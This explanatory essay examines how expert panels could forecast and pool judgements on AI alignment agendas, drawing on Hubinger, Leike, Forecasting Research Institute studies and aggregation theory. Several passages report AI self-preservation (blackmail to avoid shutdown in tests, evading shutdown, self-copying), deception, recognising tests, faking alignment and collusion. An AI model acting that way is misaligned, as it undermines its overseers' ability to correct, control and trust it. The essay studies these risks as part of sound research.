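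Organisers can test for simpler kinds of favouritism. They could give a model the same proposal twice, once as the work of its own developer and once as a competitor's, and compare the probabilities it gives. They could also describe a monitoring tool that would apply to the model's own successors, then one that would apply only to another company's models. A difference would be a good reason to ignore the model's answers. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it is impartial, because it might have recognised the test and adjusted its answers.

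For now, AI forecasters would be more useful as a comparison for an alignment panel than as members of it. The organisers could publish the AI forecasts in a separate column after the human experts have given their first estimates. Where the two sets of estimates differ, the facilitator can ask the panel what one set accounts for that the other doesn't.

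## Why do informed people disagree, and does structured discussion help?

Suppose two experts on the panel have read the same dossier and heard each other's reasons. One still gives the interpretability tool a 70% chance of working on a model that outperforms human experts, and the other gives it 5%. The organisers need to know what causes the gap, because ten minutes of conversation can remove some causes, but others remain after months of discussion.

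### Four sources of disagreement

Experts may disagree because they interpret the question differently. For example, one may be thinking of goals that researchers planted in a model, and another of goals that arise in training. The organisers can fix this by rewriting the question.

Experts may also agree on how a problem works but assign different probabilities. Two experts might both think a tool will fail if stronger models store their goals in a different form, while one considers this change 20% likely and the other 90%. Testing for it in a larger model should bring their estimates closer together.

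Sometimes experts disagree because they make different assumptions about how AI will develop. One expert expects stronger AI systems to be better versions of today's, so a tool that works now will probably keep working. The other expects that AI systems will at some point start hiding their goals from the tool. A good result on a slightly larger AI model would encourage the first expert and hardly affect the second.

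Finally, two informed people may have different standards of evidence. One may accept a careful theoretical argument that AI systems will learn to deceive, while the other won't give it much weight until a system does so outside a laboratory. They can also disagree about how much an experimental result should count, even if they agree on what the result was.

### How hard is alignment?

Researchers disagree most about how hard alignment is. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, charted the range of views on a scale with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs NP and impossible. P vs NP is an open question in computer science about whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

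*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) gives rough amounts of work for these marks, mostly estimated by language models. Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million. Alignment has taken 3,600 to 27,000 so far. Mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 on P vs NP, so that mark stands more for a missing idea than for a larger amount of work. The post's author places alignment between the steam engine and Apollo, and guesses that 10–20% of the work is done.

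In a November 2025 discussion of Olah's chart, Evan Hubinger said alignment could well be as hard as the Apollo program, because researchers had so far met only the easy versions of its main problems. People could still read a record of what a model had done and judge whether it had misbehaved, but they would lose that ability once models did things too complex for people to follow. The misaligned models researchers had found were also easy to catch, because they wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning.

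In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance of catastrophe from three possible causes of misalignment. He gave 5–10% to pretraining alone, 10–15% to later training that accidentally rewards a misaligned character, and 20–25% to training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, where a model does better by gaining money and influence. He cut the pretraining estimate to 1–5% after models grew much larger without pretraining causing misalignment. Training on long tasks still worried him most, and he thought developers had done too little of it to show whether he was right.

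Two months later Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, made a more hopeful case in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). In early 2025 he had written an internal memo because he was worried that heavily trained models were cheating, lying and, in tests, blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. By November, simple changes to training had greatly reduced this behaviour in Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Leike called the audits the best available measure, though a very imperfect one. He doubted that the improvement came mainly from models recognising tests. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 better at spotting tests, the model became less aware of them and also misbehaved less.

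Leike agrees that nobody knows how to align a system whose actions people can't understand. He still favours the plan he pursued at OpenAI, of building a trustworthy automated alignment researcher to do the rest, because people could check the work of a system at their own level. Hubinger supports this plan but thinks people must keep working on the hard parts themselves, because they may have to solve some of them to align the automated researcher, and it may not have time to solve the rest. A reader of Leike's post added that human scientists correct one another because they work independently and make different mistakes. Automated researchers built from the same model could all make the same subtle error, leaving no independent researcher to catch it.

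Leike and Hubinger had seen much the same models. The models' good behaviour can't settle the disagreement if both views predict it. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that alignment is easy. If today's models had a 90% chance of behaving well in the easy case and 80% in the hard case, seeing them behave well should raise that 50% only to 53%. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until someone builds very powerful AI.

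One commenter on Hubinger's post thought today's models were much stronger evidence that alignment is easy than Hubinger did, because they show that an intelligent system needn't be a ruthless optimiser. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that alignment is easy, and thinks today's models had a 90% chance of behaving well if it is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. Seeing the models behave well should then raise the 50% to 75%. The two sides therefore need to discuss how likely good behaviour would be in each case, as well as how the models behaved.

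### The choice of agenda

Anthropic based its research priorities on how difficult alignment might be. If alignment turned out to be moderately easy, the company expected to make progress by improving methods such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. For harder cases, it thought interpretability was the most promising approach. If alignment turned out to be impossible, the company's job would be to prove that safety techniques can't prevent disaster and to warn the world.

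Nate Soares, one of the field's best-known pessimists, argued in 2022 that most research proposals neglected what he called the sharp left turn. This is a point when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but its alignment doesn't. Someone who expects this will see little value in refining today's training methods, and may prefer new theory or a halt to AI development.

Two experts can therefore rank agendas differently even if they agree on each agenda's chance of success at every level of difficulty. In the invented example below, both experts accept the same probabilities.

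| If alignment is as hard as | Interpretability succeeds | Theory succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 80% | 30% |
| Apollo | 30% | 25% |
| P vs NP | 2% | 20% |

An optimist who gives the three difficulty levels, from easiest to hardest, probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% should put interpretability's chance of success at 64% and theory's at 28%. A pessimist who gives them 10%, 40% and 50% should put interpretability at 21% and theory at 23%. If the organisers ask only about the agendas, the experts will seem to disagree about interpretability. Asking separately about difficulty would show that their disagreement is about difficulty instead.

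People who agree about how hard alignment is may still disagree about the outcome. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, argues that even at that level of difficulty, humans would probably go extinct unless governments and developers took the risk more seriously. On this view, a funder's best investment might be getting developers to use alignment research.

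### Months of discussion with little movement

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried twice to narrow disagreements about AI risk through discussion. Neither project assessed alignment agendas, but both tested whether informed people can persuade each other about the future of AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced the scored forecasts discussed earlier, 169 people estimated the chances of disaster by 2100. Hadshar and the Institute report that participants deliberated in four stages over about five months. Scott Alexander adds in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that teams competed for cash prizes and that the organisers also rewarded persuasive arguments.

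| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that neither group persuaded the other much. Critics thought the tournament hadn't given persuasion a fair chance. Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had to consider them alongside a dozen other questions. One participant said that team discussion had dwindled, and another did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

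The Institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, with people chosen for their willingness to engage. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were researchers who worked on AI safety or knew the subject well, and who were expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

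Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks. On each call, both people had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read about AI risk and questioned specialists from organisations including DeepMind.

The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to the attention governments and the public began giving AI after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from the discussion, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

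In a survey at the end, both groups summarised each other's best arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. Different definitions of disaster explain only part of the gap. When the question changed to AI killing more than 60% of humanity, their median estimates were 32% and 1%.

Timing explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. For the next thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes, including large falls in population or well-being, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

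They also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics tended to list the steps that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group tended to list the steps that would all have to go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has five steps, and each step has a 70% chance of happening given the ones before it. The sceptic multiplies these chances and gets a 17% chance of disaster. The concerned participant gets a 17% chance of survival, and so an 83% chance of disaster. Discussing any single step won't close this gap, because the two people disagree about what happens by default.

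### What would change their minds?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of the four that were developed further. The table gives group medians for some of the events, all with a 2030 deadline. "Risk" is the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens.

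| Event | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| METR or a similar group finds that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
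| The tournament's median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| An AI is found to have swung or heavily influenced a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |

Four of the concerned group's five most informative questions were about alignment, although two of these were versions of the METR question. The sceptics were more interested in demonstrations of harmful behaviour and in weapons that could kill everyone. Both groups thought the theoretical solution was 5% likely, but it would nearly eliminate the concerned group's fear and leave the sceptics' forecast unchanged. A funder who wants to reassure both groups therefore needs different evidence for each.

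The METR question had the largest expected effect on the gap between the groups, but that effect was small. For one typical pair, with forecasts of 0.2% and 22.9%, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average. Most of that narrowing would come from the case where METR finds no dangerous abilities, which would make the concerned person less worried. If METR did find them, the gap would widen to 30 points, because the concerned person's forecast would rise much more than the other person's.

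The sceptics' low starting point also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because the average of their possible future forecasts must equal their current one.

The participants sometimes disagreed about whether an event should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. For example, they considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten people thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others as a sign that people had managed to control it.

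### Which cruxes have events tested?

The clearest test so far concerns a weak crux. The concerned group gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI solved one of the Millennium Problems in 2026, which seems to settle the question. But the groups' median forecasts for the risk of catastrophe if this happened were 20% and 0.12%, hardly different from their other forecasts. Even a famous AI milestone can therefore be very weak evidence about alignment.

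Another crux was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power. Qualifying behaviour included cyberattacks the AI launched on its own initiative and attempts to manipulate people. Anthropic has since investigated cyberattacks by its models on real systems, and models have attempted blackmail in tests. But retraining a misbehaving model, as Leike describes, wouldn't count as trying to disable or destroy it, even if the behaviour was exactly what the sceptics had wanted to see.

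The METR question is still open because no published finding appears to meet all three of its conditions. It may also be hard to settle, because "avoiding shutdown" could mean renting several cloud servers so that one copy restarts another, or the much harder task of breaking into secure computing centres. As for the theoretical solution, Hubinger and Leike both still called alignment unsolved when they wrote.

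Some researchers have recorded updates to their views. Hubinger lowered his estimate for pretraining, Leike wrote that he had never been more optimistic, and Transformer reported David Dalrymple's much lower estimate of extinction risk. But none of them is among the five researchers named in the crux: Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Nobody seems to have published a follow-up with new estimates from the 22 participants or the tournament's superforecasters, either.

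### Is lasting disagreement a failure?

The result is disappointing for a funder who wanted a probability. The final medians of 0.12% and 20% differ by a factor of more than 160, so at least one group is probably very wrong, and two months of work didn't show which. The cruxes were disappointing too, because answering even the best question for each person would typically remove only 5–10% of that person's uncertainty.

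But the result is weaker evidence against discussion than it looks. The organisers chose people who strongly disagreed and left out everyone with views in between. Extinction by 2100 is also a much harder subject than whether a tool will find planted goals in 2028. On narrower questions, people are more likely to share an understanding of the problem and disagree only about numbers or wording. Discussion can help with those disagreements.

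Even if the two sides had agreed, their forecasts could still have been wrong, because people can converge by deferring to whoever argues best or has the most prestige. The disagreement that remained was informative because it ruled out the explanation that the two sides had never properly listened to each other. It also showed that most of the gap wouldn't close by 2030, so a funder who waited until then for a consensus would probably be disappointed.

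The cruxes people name are less reliable. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to change their forecasts very little, yet some lowered their forecasts substantially during the project because governments were paying attention. They also twice estimated the risk of catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. Their median estimate was 37% after ten minutes' thought, and 17% after about an hour on a fuller version of the question.

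An alignment panel should therefore treat a crux as an expert's guess about her own future opinion, and check whether the guess was right. When a result comes in, the organisers can ask her for a new forecast before reminding her what she predicted. The 22 participants from 2023 could provide a first test in 2030, when most of their cruxes are due to resolve.

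## What is lost when disagreeing judgements become one number?

Suppose two experts finish an elicitation as far apart as they began, with one giving an agenda a 2% chance of success and the other giving it 60%. The funder wants one probability, and the organisers could report either 31% or 15%, depending on how they pool the answers. Neither figure matches either expert's view. A funder who reads "31%" will think the panel sees a modest chance, when one expert thinks the agenda is close to hopeless and the other thinks it will probably work.

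### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

The 31% comes from linear pooling, the weighted average that Cooke's method uses, here with equal weights.

The 15% comes from logarithmic pooling. The organisers turn each probability into odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and take the geometric mean. The odds are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The square root of their product is 0.175, which converts back to a probability of 0.175/1.175, or about 15%.

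The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for linear pooling. Suppose one expert has taken all the evidence into account, the other has nothing to add, and the funder can't tell which is which. Then the right answer is equally likely to be 2% or 60%, so the funder should act on the average, 31%.

Logarithmic pooling suits experts who started from the same view and then learned different things. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither sees a monster, so each gives the third bed a probability of about 50%. Linear pooling leaves that probability at 50%, while logarithmic pooling raises it to about 95%, which is much more sensible.

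A single very low probability can sharply reduce the result of logarithmic pooling. If the pessimist had said 0.02% instead of 2%, the average would have dropped only from 31% to 30%, but the logarithmic pool would have dropped from 15% to 1.7%. That larger drop is appropriate if she knows of a fatal flaw, but not if she chose the number carelessly. Linear pooling is vulnerable to estimates that are much too high. A commenter on the essay imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the average is about one in 100, which would make a ticket seem well worth buying.

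Each rule also has a mathematical flaw. Suppose exactly one of three agendas will be the first to reach some goal, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different agenda and 25% to each of the other two. If the organisers average the log odds for each agenda separately, every agenda gets 32.5%, and the total is about 97% instead of 100%. They can rescale the figures to total 100%, but then an agenda's probability depends on whether anyone asked about its rivals.

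With linear pooling, the result depends on whether the judgements are pooled before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose everyone agrees that a new result is four times as likely if the agenda will work as if it won't. The pessimist should move from 2% to 8% and the optimist from 60% to 86%, for an average of 47%. But updating the pooled 31% on the same evidence gives 64%. The second answer is higher because the optimist's view made the result more likely, so his view should now get more than half the weight. With logarithmic pooling, the answer is 41% either way. Neyman notes that no pooling rule has all the properties people want.

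He reports that logarithmic pooling has typically done better than linear pooling on real forecasts. Another commenter on the essay simulated experts who watch the same events but stop watching at different times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts, so logarithmic pooling does better. The simulation could describe an agenda's insiders, who hear about results first, but not two people who have read the same dossier and still say 2% and 60%.

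### Pushing the pooled forecast further

Both rules can be too cautious when experts have separate evidence. Neyman imagines a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Two experts each see one toss land heads, so each gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads. If they saw the same toss, 2/3 is the right answer for the pair. If they saw different tosses, the pair has seen two heads and should say 3/4. Forecasters call this extremizing: moving the pooled probability further from the base rate, which here is the 1/2 both experts would have given before seeing a toss.

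Moving a pooled probability closer to 0 or 1 often improves it. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää and colleagues, 2015) shows that, for one common pooling rule, a small move of this kind is more likely to improve a forecast than to harm it.

The case is weaker when experts share evidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) works through an example where two experts each see two events, one of which is shared. With the same coin, suppose the shared toss is heads, the first expert's own toss is heads and the second's is tails. Their forecasts are 75% and 50%, which average 62.5%. But together they have seen two heads and one tail, which implies 60%. The average counts the shared toss twice, so here the organisers should move the forecast towards the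 base rate.

The organisers also need to know the base rate. Suppose two experts with separate evidence both give an agenda a 25% chance of success. If both started from a base rate of 50%, each expert's evidence lowered the estimate, and combining the evidence gives 10%. Had they started from 10%, the evidence would have raised both estimates, and combining it would give 50%.

Alignment agendas have no track record from which to take a base rate, and the result of extremizing depends heavily on the base rate. For the experts who said 2% and 60%, full extremizing would give 3% with a base rate of 50%, 22% with 10% and 37% with 5%. Organisers could use past questions to estimate how much to extremize, but they would need many. Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted their method to forecasts for about a million mortgages and 73,000 used cars. An alignment panel would do better not to extremize its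 pooled figure.

### Multiply first or pool first?

An agenda usually has to get through several steps, and whether the experts' estimates are pooled before or after multiplying across those steps can change the answer even more than the pooling rule. Suppose success takes two steps, which both experts consider independent. One expert gives each step 90% and the other gives each step 10%. Averaging their estimates for each step and then multiplying gives a 25% chance of success, while multiplying each expert's estimates first and then averaging gives 41%.

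If the organisers first average the two experts' probabilities for each step, both steps get 50%, and the agenda gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If they first multiply each expert's own probabilities, one expert gives the agenda 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and the other gives it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which average 41%.

If one of these experts is broadly right about both steps, the 25% is too low. Success at the first step would then be strong evidence that the optimist is right, and the chance of success at the second would rise from 50% to 82%. Pooling step by step ignores this. Wagner (2011) notes in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* that people have often recommended keeping any independence that all the experts accept. Here that would mean reporting 25%, although the experts' disagreement is a reason to expect the steps to succeed or fail together.

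Dietrich and List (2013) defend pooling judgements on the basic questions and deriving answers to the other questions from the results. This is reasonable if different experts are likely to be right about different steps, such as whether a tool will work and whether companies will adopt it.

But pooling each step first can produce an overall probability that no expert on the panel holds. In the earlier four-step example, two experts disagreed about every step but both arrived at 6% overall. Pooling their judgements on each step before combining the steps gives almost 10%.

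For alignment, it is usually safer to multiply each expert's probabilities before pooling across experts, because the same belief about the difficulty of alignment probably influences an expert's answers to most of the technical steps. This requires every expert to answer every step. If the organisers ask each group only about the steps it knows best, they have to pool the answers to each step before multiplying.

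Logarithmic pooling doesn't avoid the problem. Pooling the steps first again gives 25%, but multiplying first now gives 17%.

### Twenty experts who make the same mistake

A panel of 20 sounds like a lot of evidence, but people who read the same papers and learned from the same teachers tend to be wrong together. Suppose each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ. The error of the average of n experts then has variance

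σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

For m independent experts, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Experts on the panel | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

A panel of any size is at most as informative as 1/ρ independent experts, where ρ is the correlation between the panel members' errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985) called such limits "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

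Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, measured the correlation in real panels. For each seed question, they recorded whether each expert's median was too high or too low, then checked how often experts missed in the same direction. The average correlation was about 0.55 among eight experts on how radioactive releases spread and 0.32 among five Dutch property investors. By the formula, the eight were equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts and the five to about 2.2. These figures are rough because the measure ignores the size of each miss.

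One study ruled out independence in 12 of the 26 expert panels it tested, which the researchers thought was fewer than many people would expect. But dependence showed up mostly in the panels with many seed questions, so tests with fewer questions may have missed it.

Correcting for shared error has had mixed results. Kallen and Cooke tried a formula that accounts for the correlation, and on the radioactivity panel its statistical accuracy was 0.0001, against 0.15 for equal weights. Kevin Wilson's *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (2017) examined every study in the TU Delft database and found that, where experts' answers were correlated, models that included the correlation made better forecasts. Wilson's evidence is stronger, because Kallen and Cooke tried one formula on two panels.

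Nobody seems to have measured the correlation among alignment researchers. If it is around 0.5, adding more of them to a panel of five provides little extra information, and the organisers should look for people with different training. Suppose a panel has five alignment researchers and five people from another field, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and 0.1 between them. Together they provide about as much information as 2.9 independent experts, which is more than any number of alignment researchers could provide alone.

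### Agendas that fail together

A funder choosing a portfolio of agendas needs to know how their chances of success are related, and separate forecasts for each agenda don't include that information. Suppose each of three agendas has a 20% chance of success, and one success is enough. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, if they are independent, but 20% if they all succeed or all fail together.

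Disagreement among experts also links the agendas' chances of success. Suppose an optimist gives each of the three a 35% chance, a pessimist gives each 5%, and both consider them independent. The average for each agenda is still 20%. But the optimist thinks there is a 73% chance that at least one works, and the pessimist thinks there is a 14% chance. The average of those two figures is 43%, whereas treating the agendas as independent with a 20% chance each gives 49%.

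Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the correlation between failures matters for laboratories that plan to combine several safety techniques. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, and using ten would be no safer than using one.

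They then compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in AI abilities or models that learn early to fake good behaviour. Three techniques fit easily into how laboratories already train models: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Five of the seven conditions might defeat all three. Only one might defeat both debate and representation engineering, which edits a model's internal activity. In that condition, good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. It might defeat every technique except Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

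These are the two researchers' own judgements, which they call exploratory, and some are inconsistent. For example, their table shows no problems with deception or collusion for iterated amplification, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. A panel could replace the table's ticks and crosses with probabilities.

Still, their advice for funders follows from the arithmetic. A technique that is more likely to fail can be the better investment if it fails in different circumstances from the projects a funder already backs. Suppose a funder backs an interpretability project with a 20% chance of success. Adding a second project that also has a 20% chance, but succeeds only when the first does, leaves the chance that at least one succeeds at 20%. Adding a theory project with an independent 12% chance instead raises it to about 30%.

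The funder needs to ask about each new project, "If everything we already fund fails, what is the chance that this works?" Experts may find such questions hard. In experiments reported in *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) found that training and averaging the answers from several ways of asking both helped people judge how two quantities are related.

The answers may also differ by funder. Dung and Mai think private laboratories are unlikely to pursue Scientist AI or iterated amplification, because either would probably reduce performance too much, and suggest that publicly funded projects pursue them instead. A government that copied the laboratories' portfolio would mostly fund protection against the same failures the laboratories already address.

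### Reporting more than one number

When experts estimate a quantity, such as the percentage of hidden goals a tool will find, the organisers can publish the whole pooled distribution. If one camp expects about 30% and the other about 90%, the average of their distributions has two peaks, and its median may be near 60%, a result neither camp expects.

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, describe a case in which a pooled distribution with two peaks would be misleading. You see 70 heads in 100 tosses of a coin, and a colleague sees 30 heads in another 100. Averaging your distributions for the coin's bias gives peaks near 70% and 30%, although the best estimate from all 200 tosses is 50%. Logarithmic pooling gives a single peak at 50%, but it is as wide as if you had seen only 100 tosses between you. But if two alignment camps have seen mostly the same evidence and interpret it differently,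 there is no particular reason to expect the truth to lie halfway between them.

For a yes-or-no question, the organisers can report each camp separately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, the final medians for the risk from AI were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Linear pooling of these medians gives 10% and logarithmic pooling gives 1.7%, a sixfold difference. The two original figures are more informative than either pooled figure. The organisers should define the camps in advance, for example by how hard members think alignment is, so that nobody can draw the boundaries to suit a conclusion.

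Another option is to report a range, such as "between 2% and 60%". This avoids judging which expert is right, but the range can only widen as more people join, and one careless answer can stretch it to 0% or 100%.

Even a wide range of estimates may be enough to decide whether to fund an agenda. Suppose the agenda would cost $100 million and experts put its chance of success between 2% and 60%. A funder who values success at more than $5 billion should pay even at 2%, and one who values it at less than $167 million should refuse even at 60%. The experts' disagreement matters only to funders who value success between those two amounts.

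Suppose this funder values success at $250 million and could first pay $5 million for a pilot study that would show which expert is right. The table gives the expected gain or loss from each choice.

| Choice | If the optimist is right | If the pessimist is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the agenda now | +$50m | −$95m | −$22.5m |
| Run the pilot, then decide | +$45m | −$5m | +$20m |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

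The pilot comes within $5 million of the best choice on each expert's view, though it isn't the best on either. A funder who saw only "31%" would have compared the first and last rows and turned the agenda down. Real pilots rarely settle a dispute this clearly, so their advantage would be smaller.

### The choice still has to be made

A decision-maker could fairly reply that all this detail only postpones the problem. In another of Neyman's examples, a hurricane is heading for Miami, and three equally trusted weather models give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of a direct hit. The governor has to decide whether to evacuate and wants one number from the meteorologist. Linear pooling gives 35% and logarithmic pooling gives 31%. If the governor would evacuate above 20%, both numbers lead to the same decision.

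A funder's decision implies a probability of success even if the funder never states one. If there is no option to run a pilot first, anyone who turns down a $100 million agenda when success is worth $250 million is acting as if its chance of success were below 40%. Writing the probability down at least lets other people challenge it.

The plain average has an advantage for a choice like this because the funder's expected gain rises in proportion to the probability of success. Using 31% gives an expected loss of $22.5 million, the same as averaging the results under the two experts' views. Using the 15% from logarithmic pooling gives an expected loss of $63 million. A funder who has no idea which expert is right should therefore use the average, even if logarithmic pooling has the better record across many forecasts.

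The organisers should choose the pooling rule before anyone answers. Otherwise, someone who has seen the results could pick the rule that gives 31% to save the agenda, or the one that gives 15% to end it.

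## Can a good record on answerable questions be trusted for an unprecedented problem?

Organisers test experts on seed questions because they expect those who do well to do well on the target question too. Ada predicted detection rates well, so this assumption is fairly safe for her if the target question is the same tool's detection rate a year later. It is much less safe if the question is whether the tool will work on a model that outperforms human experts, because nobody has seen such a model.

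A good record on seed questions is a reason to trust an expert's answer to the target question only if both kinds of question require roughly the same skill and the same causes drive both results. Someone must also eventually score answers to questions like the target. Otherwise, nobody can find out whether experts who score well on seed questions also answer these questions well.

### Does skill on seeds carry over?

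Predicting the results of experiments on today's models requires knowing the methods, understanding trends and recognizing weak experiments. Judging a much stronger model also requires some idea of what changes once a model understands how people are testing it. These skills probably overlap, but nobody has measured by how much. Even a large overlap might not help a funder choose between rival views. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with views on extinction, so giving more weight to accurate forecasters would hardly have changed the group's extinction forecast.

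The seed questions and the target may differ more in the causes that determine their answers than in the skills needed to answer them. Toxicologists can learn about humans from animal tests because the species share much of their biology. Alignment researchers disagree about whether today's models and far stronger ones are alike in the relevant ways. Suppose one expert believes a tool for finding hidden goals will keep working, and another believes it will fail once models learn to recognise it. If both expect it to work on every model released before then, they will give the same answers to every seed question and receive the same weight. They will still give probabilities of 70% and 5% on the target, and adding more seed questions of the same kind will leave their weights equal.

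*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in training AI agents to do alignment research. Developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn enough to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the agent may learn to predict test scores and little else. Nobody can check this directly without a reliable way to judge the new experiment. The argument applies equally to a human expert whose judgement is given weight because they predicted test scores well. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, a theory good enough to predict when a skill will transfer and a better way of checking the final task, but alignment organisers have neither.

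Organisers could at least measure how well accuracy carries over from one generation of models to the next. A panel could answer seed questions about this year's models, then similar questions about the models of the next two years. If the same people stayed the most accurate, the organisers would have some reason to trust them one generation further ahead. If the best forecasters became average after a single generation, their seed scores should count for little on more distant questions. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) expected accuracy to fade as forecasts extend further ahead, but said no one yet knew how fast.

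Some targets can never be scored. The funder will know the tool's detection rate by the end of 2028, but will never see what would have happened without the grant. A low forecast can also prevent its own test, because if a panel gives an agenda a 5% chance of success and the funder turns it down, nobody learns whether it would have worked. Scores would then come mostly from agendas that panels liked, and good ideas they had wrongly rejected would stay hidden. Old long-range forecasts from other fields are a poor substitute. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of them and found the results hard to learn from, partly because many forecasters had worded their predictions vaguely.

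### No past cases to count

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that putting a number on AI existential risk makes speculation look like measurement. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident by counting past accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics. There are no comparable cases and no such theory for an AI catastrophe, so any estimate rests only on personal judgement.

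The engineers who first used expert judgement on reactor accidents could break a rare accident down into smaller failures that people had observed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that this depends on specifying in advance how a system might fail. The workshop's organisers think that is possible for reactors and aircraft but not for the most capable AI systems. Counting the harm AI has done so far wouldn't help much either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for current technology.

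Seed questions are also nearly useless for testing judgement about very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster gives 100 events a 1% chance each, another gives them 0.01%, and none of them happens. Their average Brier scores differ by only 0.0001, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Even if the first forecaster were exactly right, there would be a 37% chance that none of the events happened, so the test can't show who is closer.

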